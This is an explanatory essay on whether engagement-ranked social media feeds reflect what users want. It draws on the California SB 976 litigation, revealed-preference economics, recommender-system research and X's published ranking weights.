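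Davila's legal conclusion depends only on engagement. He denied protection because the companies leave it to a model to predict what will hold each user's attention, and that reason would apply even if engagement had nothing to do with interest. The additional claim that feeds reflect users' interests came largely from the companies, which argued that their feeds convey messages to users. TikTok said its message was that "we think you will find it informative and/or entertaining", YouTube said its message was that a user would probably find the videos "interesting and enriching", and Meta said its message was that its services reflect people's "particular interests and preferences". Davila rejected the argument that these were messages but kept the description of what the feeds contain.

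That description fits poorly with California's argument for the law, which is that algorithmic feeds cause children anxiety, depression and poor sleep. The two don't contradict each other, because children can have interests that are bad for them. But calling a feed addictive usually implies that people keep using it when they would rather stop, and a feed that only reflected their interests wouldn't have that effect.

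Commentators have emphasised different parts of the ruling. EPIC (2026), a privacy campaign group that filed a brief supporting California, quotes the mirror sentence but summarises the decision as being about showing users "whatever will make them use the service more". Mike Masnick, who writes for the technology policy site Techdirt, focuses on what interests users. In *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, Masnick (2026) argues that a site's judgement about what its users want is an opinion, and that opinions are expression. He adds that publishers and shops have always tried to reflect their customers' tastes.

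Masnick has a good point about audiences, since a magazine editor who guesses what readers would enjoy is still editing. He assumes, though, that the platform has formed a judgement about what its users want. Its staff instead decided that certain predicted actions, with certain weights, would serve as a substitute. Courts will decide whether that decision counts as speech, but whether the substitute is any good is an empirical question.

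A feed also differs from a mirror because its ranking depends on weights the company chooses. In the earlier invented example, the post likely to attract replies ranked first because a reply counted ten times as much as a click. If the company cuts the weight of a reply to 1, the other post ranks first, by 0.20 to 0.13, even though the user, their history and the predictions have not changed. Two companies with different weights could therefore show this person different feeds based on the same behaviour.

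### Revealed preference

When Judge Nelson wrote of "revealed preferences", he was using a term from economics. Economists once explained purchases by *utility*, the satisfaction a person gets from goods, which nobody could observe. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to start from the purchases instead. Suppose that a shopper buys a basket of goods x at prices p, when another basket, y, would have cost no more:

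p·x ≥ p·y

Here p·x is the total cost of basket x. The shopper could have bought y but chose x, which reveals a preference for x over y. Samuelson added a consistency condition, now called the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. It says that a shopper who has revealed a preference for x over y must not buy y at other prices if x is affordable at those prices. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed that when a finite set of purchases meets a somewhat stronger condition, some utility function would produce exactly those purchases, so the shopper behaves *as if* maximising it.

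This was a gain for economics because it replaced guesses about people's minds with a condition that could be tested against data. Clicks can also fail that test, for example when a reader picks article A over B when A is at the top of the screen, but B over A when B is at the top.

A feed also differs from a shop in ways that matter to the theory. Samuelson's shopper knows the goods and their prices and can choose anything within budget. A person scrolling through a feed sees a few posts at a time, chosen by the platform, and may click on one only to find out what it is. Scrolling past a post is also ambiguous, because the person doesn't know what comes next.

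Even perfectly consistent choices don't establish that people get what is good for them. That takes a further premise, which is easiest to see when the steps are written out:

1. A reader clicked on A when B was available.
2. The reader prefers A to B.
3. The reader is better off with A than with B.

A click on A shows that a reader prefers A to B only if the reader knew what both were and chose between them. Concluding that A is also better for the reader requires a further assumption, that people choose what is best for them. Samuelson's axiom doesn't include that assumption, but economists often add it when they judge policies, and it is reasonable for many everyday purchases. Someone who says that a feed "gives people what they want" may mean only that it matches their preferences, but the phrase is reassuring because it also suggests that the feed is good for them.

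### Names, accuracy, data and money

Most people who read a feed as a record of what its users want have never heard of Samuelson. They have more ordinary reasons.

One reason is the wording used for feeds and scores. TikTok and X both call their main personalised feed "For You", and people who build such systems commonly describe a high-scoring item as "relevant". These words describe what the user wants, but the score estimates the chance of a tap or a completed video. A name can also mislead in the opposite direction. In California, a feed counts as an "addictive feed" whether or not anyone has become addicted to it. NetChoice complained that the phrase was pejorative, but the Ninth Circuit held that this didn't make the law too vague to enforce.

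People also easily mistake success at predicting the label for success at measuring the attribute. "These personalized feeds work," Nelson wrote, before explaining that websites use them to maximise people's time on the site and bring them back. The feeds do work in that sense, and users see this when they linger over a few cooking videos and find more the next day. They may naturally feel understood. The change shows that the system recorded their behaviour and responded to it, which it would also do for videos they regretted watching.

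The amount of data strengthens the impression that a predicted feed shows what its users want. TikTok told the court that it has more than 170 million monthly users in the United States, and YouTube said that it hosts 20 billion videos. With records on that scale, a company can estimate the chance of a click very precisely. The precision makes the estimate look authoritative, even though more data do not narrow the gap between what people click and what they want.

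Companies also have commercial reasons to favour this interpretation. The longer people spend on a platform, the more advertising it can show them, and PPC Land expects SB 976 to reduce how much advertising companies can show to minors in California and how closely they can target it. A company is also less exposed to blame for what users see if it is only giving them what they want. These motives don't make the interpretation false, but they give the organisations with the best data for testing it little incentive to publish a result that goes against them.

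### Objections to inferring wants from choices

In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen attacked the premise that people's choices show what benefits them. He thought economists had defined preference so broadly that people appeared to be serving their own interests whatever they did. Sen distinguished *sympathy*, in which another person's welfare affects one's own, from *commitment*, in which a person knowingly chooses something that leaves them worse off than an available alternative, for instance out of duty.

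He illustrated the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy calls this unfair. The second asks which apple he would have taken, and the first says the small one. The second replies that the first has no reason to complain, since he got the apple he would have chosen. If choices always showed what was best for the chooser, the second boy would be right. The complaint makes sense because the first boy wanted the large apple and would have taken the small one only out of good manners.

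Commitment is common online. A nurse who replies to a false claim about vaccines may do so from a sense of duty and dislike doing it. A model trained on replies treats this the same as a reply in a pleasant conversation, and may show the nurse more false claims as a result. Sen also pointed out that people have preferences about their own preferences. For example, a smoker may wish they enjoyed smoking less, but a log of cigarettes smoked would not show that wish.

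Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, questioned the earlier step from choice to preference. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), he argued that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so nobody can infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the person believed. Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead, so his choice doesn't show that he preferred death to a life with her. Similarly, a user who clicks on a misleading headline may not want the article behind it.

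Hausman thought preferences are good evidence of welfare when people are well informed, able to judge what benefits them and concerned with their own benefit. A platform can apply this standard by asking how often its users meet those conditions. Someone looking up a bus timetable probably meets them, but someone who opens an app at two in the morning and can't put it down probably doesn't. Economists have modelled how impulsive use can rise while the user's benefit falls.

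In their 2016 paper *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, Michael Ekstrand and Martijn Willemsen wrote that recommender research had come to resemble behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied observable behaviour and set aside what people reported about their own minds. They argued that developers should also listen to what users say they want, including how they would like their habits to change. A log of past behaviour contains little about a habit that a person hopes to acquire. The paper is an argument about methods and doesn't measure how much behaviour differs from stated wants on any given platform.

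### The case for trusting behaviour

Stated preferences are also an imperfect measure of what people want. People tend to give answers that make them look good, which survey researchers call *social desirability bias*, and they also misremember. In *The Immensely Inflated News Audience* (2009), for example, the political scientist Markus Prior compared Americans' survey answers about watching network news with Nielsen ratings. The survey answers overstated the audience threefold on average, and up to eightfold in some demographic groups.

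Prior's comparison concerns what people say they did, and exaggerating about the past isn't quite the same as misreporting a wish. Some of those respondents may have sincerely wanted to watch more news than they did. Still, a company that trained its feed on similar answers could fill it with worthy programmes that nobody watches, because people can say they like documentaries without taking the time to watch them.

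The other main defence of relying on behaviour is that disregarding it is paternalistic, meaning that it overrides people's choices for their own good. Suppose a woman reads celebrity gossip every evening and tells a researcher that she ought to read more about foreign policy. A platform that removes the gossip has decided that her answer shows what she wants better than her reading does. But she may enjoy gossip after work and have given the answer she thought an educated person should give.

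This objection is strong against a company that replaces clicks with its own idea of quality. It is much weaker when the user has asked for the change, as someone might ask a friend to hide the biscuits. The platform still has to decide how much weight to give that request when the same user clicks on gossip an hour later. It can't avoid the decision by following the clicks, because that amounts to ignoring the request. Children are a special case. John Stuart Mill excluded them from his well-known argument against paternalism, and SB 976 applies to minors and leaves the decision to their parents.

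Meta also argued, in a filing quoted in MediaPost's *Platforms Press To Halt California Ban*, that without behavioural data its feeds would drift towards whatever is popular with the majority, "drowning out smaller communities' voices, interests, and preferences". This is plausible, since a teenager with an unusual hobby is probably better served by a feed based on their behaviour than by a list of the most popular posts. But the argument only supports using behavioural data over using no personal information. It doesn't show whether clicks are a better label than a combination of clicks and answers, which is the comparison a company choosing a label has to make.

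The defenders are right that surveys should not automatically be trusted over behaviour. A disagreement between the two doesn't by itself show which is wrong. To find out, researchers have to ask in a way that makes people less likely to give respectable answers, or compare both with other evidence.

### Young adults and the news

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce the problem of people giving respectable answers. They recruited Americans aged 18 to 24 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and ran surveys and interviews in October and December 2024. All of them used social media for news at least a few times a week.

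The survey compared what people said they wanted from news with the posts they engaged with. The researchers judged a post's quality by its source's reliability rating from NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites. The 20 people in the final sample said they wanted high-quality information but often engaged with low-quality posts. Many said they cared about quality and blamed the algorithms for ranking posts by engagement instead. Ranking can explain why they saw low-quality posts, but it doesn't fully explain why they engaged with them.

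In the interviews, Kim and colleagues asked participants to act as designers and build a news feed for a *persona*, an invented user with a described background. The idea was that people have less need to flatter themselves when choosing for someone else. The feeds they built used more reliable sources than a comparison feed designed to maximise engagement, and participants also found them more satisfying.

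The study can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers took its existence as established and deliberately excluded people who didn't show it. They excluded only 4 people for that reason and found 34 eligible, which hints that the gap may be common. But those numbers are small, and everyone came from a panel of regular paid participants, who may be unusual in how they use the internet.

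The persona task may not have stopped participants from giving respectable answers, as it was designed to do. Choosing for somebody else removes one reason to give such answers but could add another, since people often recommend healthier food to others than they order themselves. Participants also knew that a researcher was studying their choices. They reported satisfaction with a feed for an imaginary person and never had to use it themselves for a week. Studies that ask people about posts from their own feeds, as researchers have done on X, can better measure the conflict.

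The reliability ratings are themselves a proxy, because they describe the source rather than the particular post. A reliable newspaper can publish a dull or useless article. Someone who engages with a joke from an unrated or poorly rated account hasn't necessarily acted against their own wishes.

Participants prioritized trustworthiness and diversity, but they also included material that was entertaining or relevant to the persona, and they adjusted the mix to the persona's social circumstances. If they had only been trying to look responsible, they would have had little reason to include entertainment.

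## How people can use a product more and benefit less

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model in which people can spend more time on a product and return to it more often without being better served, even if the company cares only about making its users happy. Product makers usually take such increases as a sign that they are serving people better.

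A guest at a party might eat nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could take this as a sign that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be the right decision. The host can't tell these cases apart by watching how much the guest eats.

### Two selves

The model divides a person into an impulsive self and a deliberate self, and makes these assumptions:

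- The deliberate self decides whether to open the product, using an accurate estimate of what an average visit is worth.
- During a visit, the impulsive self reacts first. If it likes the current item, the person moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to leave.
- Each item takes time that the person could have spent on something else.
- At some point the deliberate self has had enough, and further items in that visit are worth nothing to it.
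- The platform wants to benefit the user but sees only how many items they view.

"Benefit" here means benefit to the deliberate self, whose preferences Kleinberg and colleagues chose to treat as the person's real ones. Some people would dispute that choice. The woman who reads celebrity gossip every evening but says she ought to read about foreign policy may have a deliberate self that is too strict.

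### Why people return to a feed that serves them badly

In a simplified version, the impulsive self makes every decision to continue, and two numbers describe each feed, the value of an item and the chance s that the user stops after it. The average visit then lasts 1/s items. Suppose that the time each item takes would be worth 0.3 if spent elsewhere (all figures are invented).

| | Value per item | Chance of stopping after each item | Average items per visit | Net benefit per visit |
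|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 × (1.0 − 0.3) = +1.4 |
| Feed B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 | 5 × (0.1 − 0.3) = −1.0 |

If the platform offered only feed B, the deliberate self would never open it. But suppose the platform shows A on half of visits and B on the other half, and the user can't tell in advance which will appear. The average visit then lasts 3.5 items and has a net benefit of +0.2. The user keeps returning because the average visit is still worth slightly more than doing something else. Compared with feed A alone, viewing has risen by 75% and the user's benefit has fallen by 86%.

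The platform could use B for up to 58% of visits before the average benefit fell to zero. If it instead mixed the two feeds item by item, the average visit would last about 2.9 items and provide a benefit of about +0.7, half of what A alone provides.

Retention is therefore weak evidence about whether a change has helped users. It suggests that they prefer the product to going without it, but they might also stay with a worse version. In practice, users differ, so some would leave earlier than others and a company might notice a gradual decline. In the model, people know what an average visit is worth to them, but someone who opens an app out of habit may keep returning even when most visits leave them worse off.

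### When longer visits are a good sign

The full model describes a feed with three quantities. The value, v, is what an item is worth while the deliberate self is still interested. The *span*, q, is the probability after each item that the deliberate self wants another. The *moreishness*, p, is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. With W as the time cost of an item, the averages for a visit are:

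items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items that the deliberate self wants. The second covers the items that the person views after the deliberate self wants to stop, which take time and provide no benefit.

With v = 1, q = 0.5, p = 0 and W = 0.3, these formulas give 2 items and +1.4, the same as feed A. The table shows what happens as the platform makes the feed more moreish. In one version nothing else changes, and in the other more moreish items are also more enjoyable, so v rises by 0.06 for every 0.1 increase in p.

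| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit, if the user visits | Benefit if value stays the same | Benefit if value rises too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.85 | 7.7 | User stays away | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 11 | User stays away | User stays away |

If value stays the same, viewing triples while the benefit shrinks to almost nothing. Just above p = 0.82, the benefit becomes negative and the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises viewing always leaves the user with a benefit of exactly zero. A company would see viewing grow steadily until the user suddenly quits, as when a heavy user announces that they are deleting their account.

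Some moreishness, the quality that makes people want to keep watching, is good for the user if value rises too. Benefit and viewing increase together at first, but then benefit falls while viewing keeps rising. The company can't tell from the length of visits which part of the table it is in.

Kleinberg and colleagues also work out when maximising viewing gives a different result from maximising benefit. This happens only if the feed people view most is more moreish than the one that benefits them most, or if it has a longer span and a lower value. The second case doesn't require impulsiveness. For instance, someone may have to watch a long series of instructional videos because nobody has shown them the short one that would have answered their question. If no item is very moreish and all items have roughly equal value, maximising engagement gives users close to the greatest possible benefit.

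A company needs information from outside its logs to find out which situation it is in, but it may not need much. It could ask a small sample of users how satisfied they were after a visit and compare their answers with the length of the visit. In the model, satisfaction eventually falls as visits get longer if moreishness is greater than span, and eventually rises if span is greater. Using survey answers to check engagement takes far fewer of them than training a ranking model does.

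The company could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. At p = 0.8, the user in the table wants 2 items but views 6. Eliminating this difference isn't necessarily the right goal, though. When value rises with moreishness, the user does better at p = 0.5, viewing one unwanted item per visit, than at p = 0, viewing none.

The effect of a design feature also depends on the content. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a break reminder as an item with low value and low moreishness. Adding reminders to a very moreish feed can cut viewing sharply and leave the user better off, but it makes little difference to a feed people already find easy to leave.

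The paper contains no data of its own. It cites experiments in which people who stopped using social media were no less happy, and sometimes happier. These results fit the model but don't test its details.

### Algorithms trained on quick choices

If hurried choices differ from considered ones, an algorithm trained on hurried choices should reproduce the difference. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automating Automaticity*, using people's tendency to favour members of their own group, which psychologists have found to be stronger in snap decisions.

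Researchers recruited 981 Americans through Prolific and asked each to choose four films from a selection of 42, with the promise of a link to watch one of them. Each film came with a review and the name of a stranger who recommended it. The reviews were real, but the researchers randomly assigned names that suggested a particular race and gender. If participants preferred films recommended by people of their own group, the films themselves therefore couldn't be the reason.

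The researchers gave some participants 15 minutes and told them this was plenty. They gave others five minutes, warned them that this wasn't much, and showed them a clock that counted down in milliseconds. They then ran a second experiment with 753 white men, which made it simpler to define each participant's own group.

In each experiment, Agan and colleagues trained one algorithm on the choices of 70% of the rushed participants and another on the choices of 70% of the unrushed participants. They then had both algorithms rank films for the remaining 30% of both groups. Each algorithm used a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, with inputs such as the film's rating, the participant's age, and the race and gender suggested by the recommender's name.

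| Advantage for films recommended by the participant's own group | Unrushed | Rushed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: participants' choices | 1.4 percentage points | 3.1 percentage points |
| Experiment 1: algorithm's ranking | about 1 place | 2.7 places |
| Experiment 2: participants' choices | 0.8 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Experiment 2: algorithm's ranking | 1.9 places | 3.3 places |

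The first experiment matched the researchers' expectations. In the second, neither group showed a statistically significant preference, and the estimated preference was slightly smaller in the rushed group. But the algorithm trained on rushed choices was again the more biased one.

Agan and colleagues point out that an algorithm averages over many similar choices, which removes much of the noise, and that ranking can turn a small difference in predicted clicks into several places on a list. This explains how an algorithm can show a bias that is hard to detect in the choices it was trained on, but not why training on rushed choices produced a more biased algorithm when people showed no more bias in those choices. The second experiment is good evidence that algorithms can amplify bias, but weaker evidence that haste causes it.

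A larger repeat could help settle this. Agan's 2025 trial registration, also titled *Automating Automaticity*, describes a planned study of 3,200 white men. The researchers planned two levels of time pressure, five minutes and one minute, because they didn't know how much pressure it takes to make people choose automatically. The registry entry, last updated in July 2025, lists no results.

### Facebook's posts and friend suggestions

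Agan and colleagues also examined Facebook's News Feed algorithm, which ranked posts, and its People You May Know algorithm, which suggested new friends. In a survey of 300 users, people reported giving more thought to adding a friend than to reacting to a post, so the researchers expected more bias in News Feed.

In the United States, 662 people shared their screens over Zoom and rated posts from people among the first 60 items in their feed, from 1 ("can skip") to 7 for posts they definitely wanted to see. Interviewers noted each poster's apparent race. Among posts that users wanted equally, those from the user's own racial group ranked 1.19 places higher. The researchers also examined friend suggestions with 436 people. They found no detectable difference there and could rule out one larger than about 0.19 places.

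A study of 200 people in India, with Hindus and Muslims as the groups, found a similar advantage of 1.11 places in News Feed. It again found no detectable bias in friend suggestions, but the sample was too small to rule out a difference of up to 0.84 places.

For 104 of the American users, the researchers also recorded the ten posts they had most recently reacted to or commented on. This allows a direct comparison of what people said they wanted, what Facebook showed them and what they did:

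| Ten posts | Share from the user's own racial group |
|---|---|
| The posts users rated highest | 44.7% |
| The first posts in News Feed | 50.5% |
| The posts users had most recently interacted with | 59.9% |

The feed falls between what users said and what they did, as one would expect of a system that learns from behaviour. Participants may have given answers that made them look unprejudiced, but they didn't know that the study was about race, and none of the 50 asked to guess its purpose mentioned race.

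The comparison between the two Facebook algorithms is harder to interpret because they differ in many ways besides how quickly people make the choices, and the researchers couldn't see how either one worked. Participants also answered different questions about each algorithm. For friend suggestions, they rated how familiar the person was, which is not the same as how much they wanted to add them. The film experiments isolate the effect of haste better, but the Facebook study shows that a real feed can favour a user's own group more than the user asks for.

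The same concern applies outside social media. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an algorithm trained to predict a radiologist's in-the-moment diagnoses, when its developers hope to capture the radiologist's reflective judgement.

Agan and colleagues suggest that platforms compare quick actions, such as pausing over a post, with slower ones, such as commenting, to estimate how much haste distorts the quick ones. This would help with impulsive behaviour, but not with considered replies that people make out of duty, like the nurse's.

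### A gap without impulsiveness

Engagement can be a poor proxy even when people always choose what is best for them, because a click records that someone chose an item but not how much they valued it. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) studies this with a model in which a platform repeatedly offers a user two items. The user takes the better one, or neither if something else is more appealing.

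Popular items are moderately valuable to everyone. Niche items are worth a great deal to a small fraction of users, f, and have negative value for the rest:

value of niche items = (1 − f)/f for fans, −1 for everyone else

If 1 user in 100 is a fan, a niche item is worth 99 to that user, compared with 1 for a popular item. The average value of niche items across all users is zero, and the platform doesn't know at first who the fans are.

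When fans of other items are rare enough, the platform gets the most engagement by always offering two popular items, so the fans never see the items they would love. About 84% of offers of the popular items lead to a choice, so even a perfect match for the fans could add little to total engagement.

Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that starts by offering one popular item and one niche item. After each choice, the platform updates its estimate of the probability that the user is a fan. If the estimate falls below its starting point, the platform switches to two popular items. For a platform that values each future interaction at 99% of the one before it, this policy reduces engagement by 0.12% and raises users' total benefit by 53.4%. For a platform that values only the present interaction, it would reduce engagement by 10.6% and raise benefit by 29.3%.

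The large gain depends on the assumption that the rarer a niche's fans are, the more they enjoy it. If fans valued niche items at 5 rather than 99, finding 1 fan in 100 would matter much less. In simulations with other distributions of taste, and a platform that doesn't know those distributions, Besbes and colleagues again found that users lost significant benefit for tiny gains in engagement. We can infer little about any real platform from the exact percentage, but the model shows a type of change that an engagement test would wrongly reject.

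To solve this problem, the platform has to offer some items that most people will ignore. Break reminders and slower choices, the solution in the two-selves model, wouldn't help someone who would like a niche item but has never seen it.

### What it costs to steer a feed

Users can try to correct a feed by ignoring what they don't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates how far ahead they would have to plan for this to be worthwhile. In the paper's model, a person's deliberate self decides whether to engage with an item, their impulsive self determines for how long, and the algorithm uses their past decisions to infer what will keep them engaged longest.

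One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. They listen to the singer for longer, so the algorithm tends to play the singer. To get calm music, they have to refuse songs they would have enjoyed.

Suppose that calm music is worth 10 per recommendation and the singer 8 (invented figures). Refusing the singer once costs 8, and each later recommendation of calm music then brings a gain of 2. The listener needs four more recommendations to recover the cost, so refusing makes sense only for someone who plans more than five recommendations ahead. In general:

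planning horizon > r_b / (r_b − r_a)

Here r_b is the value of the item the user would rather have, and r_a is the value of the tempting one. If the singer were worth 9, the horizon would have to exceed 10. Someone with a shorter horizon does better by accepting what the algorithm offers, and nothing then leads the algorithm to change. The condition applies when other users' habits push the algorithm strongly towards the tempting item. Steering is easier if enough people share the listener's taste.

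A button for expressing disinterest can shorten the required horizon, even if pressing it takes some effort. Suppose pressing it has a cost of 1 and the singer holds the listener's attention twice as long as calm music does. In Shirali's solution, the listener can then signal their preference by pressing the button and refusing the singer only about half the time. This lowers the expected cost from 8 to 5 and the required horizon from five recommendations to 3.5.

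The model probably understates how hard it is for real users to correct their feeds. Shirali assumes that people know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows their strategies. Most people don't know how skipping a song will change their feed, and they may never find out whether it had the effect they wanted. A platform therefore can't assume that users who haven't corrected their feed are satisfied with it.

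### Checking early engagement against later outcomes

Companies do test whether engagement predicts something they care about more. They can't practically wait months for the result of every experiment, so they look for an early measure that leads to the same decisions as the long-term outcome would. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) reports that across 80 simulated experiments, decisions based on early engagement agreed with those based on the long-term outcome 98.4% of the time.

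Amudala built 50 of the experiments from an advertising dataset with 14 million observations, and 30 from a dataset of 7,176 users of a short-video platform. In the advertising experiments, the long-term outcome was *conversion*, meaning the person took the action the advertiser wanted. In the video experiments, it was total watch time and retention. Neither outcome measures how much users benefited. In the two-feed example, adding feed B would raise both early viewing and total viewing, so the early measure would pass this test even though users became worse off.

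The 98.4% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because launching every change without looking at any data would have achieved the same agreement. The rule was to launch a change if it improved the outcome, and the long-term outcome improved in all 50 advertising experiments and in 29 of the 30 video experiments. The experiments included too few harmful changes to show whether early engagement can detect one.

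Amudala also checked the results within groups of users. In the advertising experiments, early engagement in a group moved in the opposite direction from the overall long-term outcome in 13% of cases. In the video experiments, which grouped users by how active they were, this happened in 68% of cases. An early measure can therefore lead to the right overall decision but be misleading about many of the people affected.

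Better evidence for early measures comes from 200 real experiments at Netflix. Amudala cites a study of them by Zhang and co-authors, in which predictions from 14 days of data were 95% consistent with outcomes at 63 days. This supports using early data to forecast later data, but it doesn't establish that the later data measure benefit.

Meta has published a more thorough procedure. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, describe a software package that compares a proxy with a "primary outcome", the result a team would use if it were quick and easy to measure. The package has four levels of tests:

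1. Does the sample with known primary outcomes resemble the whole population?
2. Does the proxy match the primary outcome for individual people or items?
3. Does it give the same answer in aggregate, for instance about the effect of an experiment?
4. Does the relationship hold across different experiments, periods or places?

A proxy can fail at one level and still be useful at another. One Meta team wanted to measure how experiments affected customers' failure to pay, which takes more than 60 days to become clear. A model that predicted nonpayment was imprecise for individuals, but it agreed with the eventual result about the direction of the effect in 23 of 27 comparisons. The team accepted it for deciding whether an effect was positive or negative, and not for measuring its size. (Meta altered the published figures slightly for confidentiality.)

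In another case, a team wanted to estimate how many accounts on a messaging platform were involved in scams. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 of its more than a million accounts, but had mostly looked at ones already flagged. They judged 31.9% of the reviewed accounts to be scams, but the estimate fell to 3.0% after the team reweighted the sample to resemble the whole platform. After reweighting, the three candidate proxies caught only 17% to 32% of scams, and the team rejected all three.

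Darmon and colleagues describe six applications, of which four ended with an accepted proxy and two with every candidate rejected. The procedure can therefore stop a company from using a bad proxy, which the PROXIMA experiments could not show. But the team has to choose the primary outcome, and the tests only measure agreement with that choice. If a feed team chose 60-day retention, a feed that mixed A and B could pass all four levels. To learn about benefit, the team would have to choose an outcome closer to it, such as users' own ratings of what they saw, and collect those ratings from a representative sample of its users.

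## X: predicted likes and replies against users' own judgements

Researchers have asked users of X, formerly Twitter, whether they wanted to see the posts in their own feeds. X was also the first major platform to publish the weights in its ranking formula, so outsiders can compare the actions that raised a post's score with what users said they wanted.

### Twitter's 2023 weights

On 31 March 2023 Twitter released much of the code behind its "For You" feed. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, reviewed the release for the Knight First Amendment Institute and considered the weights its most important part. Twitter adjusted the weights often and stored them separately from the code, so it had to publish them in another file.

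Twitter soon revised that file. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that a reply was originally worth 27 retweets and a like half a retweet. A reply therefore counted as much as 54 likes. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the new weight of a reply as 13.5, or 27 likes. Tweet Hunter, a company that helps people build an audience on X, lists most of the other weights.

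| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like the tweet | 0.5 |
| Retweet it | 1 |
| Reply to it | 13.5 |
| Reply, and the tweet's author engages with the reply | 75 |
| Open the author's profile and like or reply to a post | 12 |
| Open the conversation and like or reply to a post | 11 |
| Open the conversation and stay for at least two minutes | 10 |
| Watch at least half of a video | 0.005 |
| Ask to see less, mute or block | −74 |
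| Report the tweet | −369 |

The ranking score was a weighted sum of the usual kind. Suppose that a user might see a photograph of a friend's garden or a stranger's provocative claim about immigration. With invented probabilities, and counting only likes and replies, the scores are:

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden photograph | 10% | 0.5% | 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.005 = 0.1175 |
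| Provocative claim | 2% | 3% | 0.5 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.03 = 0.415 |

The claim scores three and a half times as high as the photograph, although the user is five times as likely to like the photograph and will almost certainly not reply to either. The claim would rank first with any reply weight above 1.6, and with Twitter's original weight of 27 it leads by 0.82 to 0.185. If the claim's author engaged with one reply in three, that would add another 75 × 0.01 = 0.75 to its score.

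Replies are much rarer than likes and would barely affect the ranking if both had equal weights, so the larger weight doesn't necessarily mean that Twitter considered a reply 27 times as valuable as a like. But a predicted reply counts the same whether the user is likely to thank the author or insult them.

The negative weights can reverse the result. If the claim were 0.4 percentage points more likely than the photograph to make the user mute, block or ask to see less, the penalty of about 0.3 would cancel its lead. Narayanan welcomed the heavy weight on negative feedback because it lets users improve their feeds by indicating what they don't want. But the weight doesn't help when someone argues with a post without muting, blocking or asking to see less.

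Regardless of a user's behaviour, the ranking code also multiplied the scores of tweets from paying subscribers by between two and four. Narayanan warned against reading this as two to four times the audience, because reach also depends on how users respond and what the algorithm then learns.

### The 2026 code releases

On 10 January 2026 Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter in 2022, promised to publish the new ranking code within seven days and update it every four weeks. X announced the release on 20 January (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). According to Bessi's two-part analysis of the code, *xAI* (2026), people could read this version but couldn't run it. An update on 15 May changed 187 files.

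The May version includes a program that runs the whole process, from finding posts to ranking them. X also added code for placing advertisements and classifying posts, and a small trained model so that outsiders can try the system.

X released the small model's neural network weights, which are the numbers it learned during training. These are different from the ranking formula's weights on likes, replies and other actions. For those, X gave no numbers and says only that actions such as liking and reposting have positive weights, while blocking, muting and reporting have negative ones. Glitchwire's *X Open Sources Its Algorithm Again* notes that nobody outside the company knows whether the old figure of 13.5 still applies. The 2023 weights illustrate how the formula works, but they may not describe the current feed.

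X says that it has removed every hand-engineered feature (a signal designed by engineers) from the system. A transformer now uses the user's history of likes, replies and other engagement to estimate the probabilities of 15 actions, including "dwell", or lingering on a post. In 2023 Narayanan was pleased that Twitter didn't seem to predict whether a user would pause on a tweet while scrolling, because he thought that rewarding such pauses would promote "trashy content that people can't help rubbernecking". Without the weights, it is impossible to say how much dwell counts now.

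Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* questions whether releasing part of the code makes the feed any clearer. Narayanan had explained three years earlier that a model's behaviour usually depends more on the data it learns from than on its code. So researchers have to examine the posts people receive to find out what a feed promotes.

### Users' ratings of two feeds

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared predicted likes and replies with users' own judgements. They studied 806 American adults in February 2023, a few weeks before Twitter released its code. The participants used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts.

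A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each participant, and covered the page so that they couldn't read the tweets yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they answered "yes", "indifferent" or "no" when asked whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter. They also rated the emotions that the tweet's author expressed and the emotions they felt, and answered further questions about political tweets.

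The table shows how far the algorithm's choices differed from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the recent tweets varied. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.06 SD would put the average algorithm-chosen tweet above 52% of the recent ones, and 0.47 SD would put it above 68%.

| Difference from the most recent tweets | All tweets | Political tweets |
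|---|---|---|
| User wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 SD | −0.18 SD |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD | +0.75 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD | +0.37 SD |

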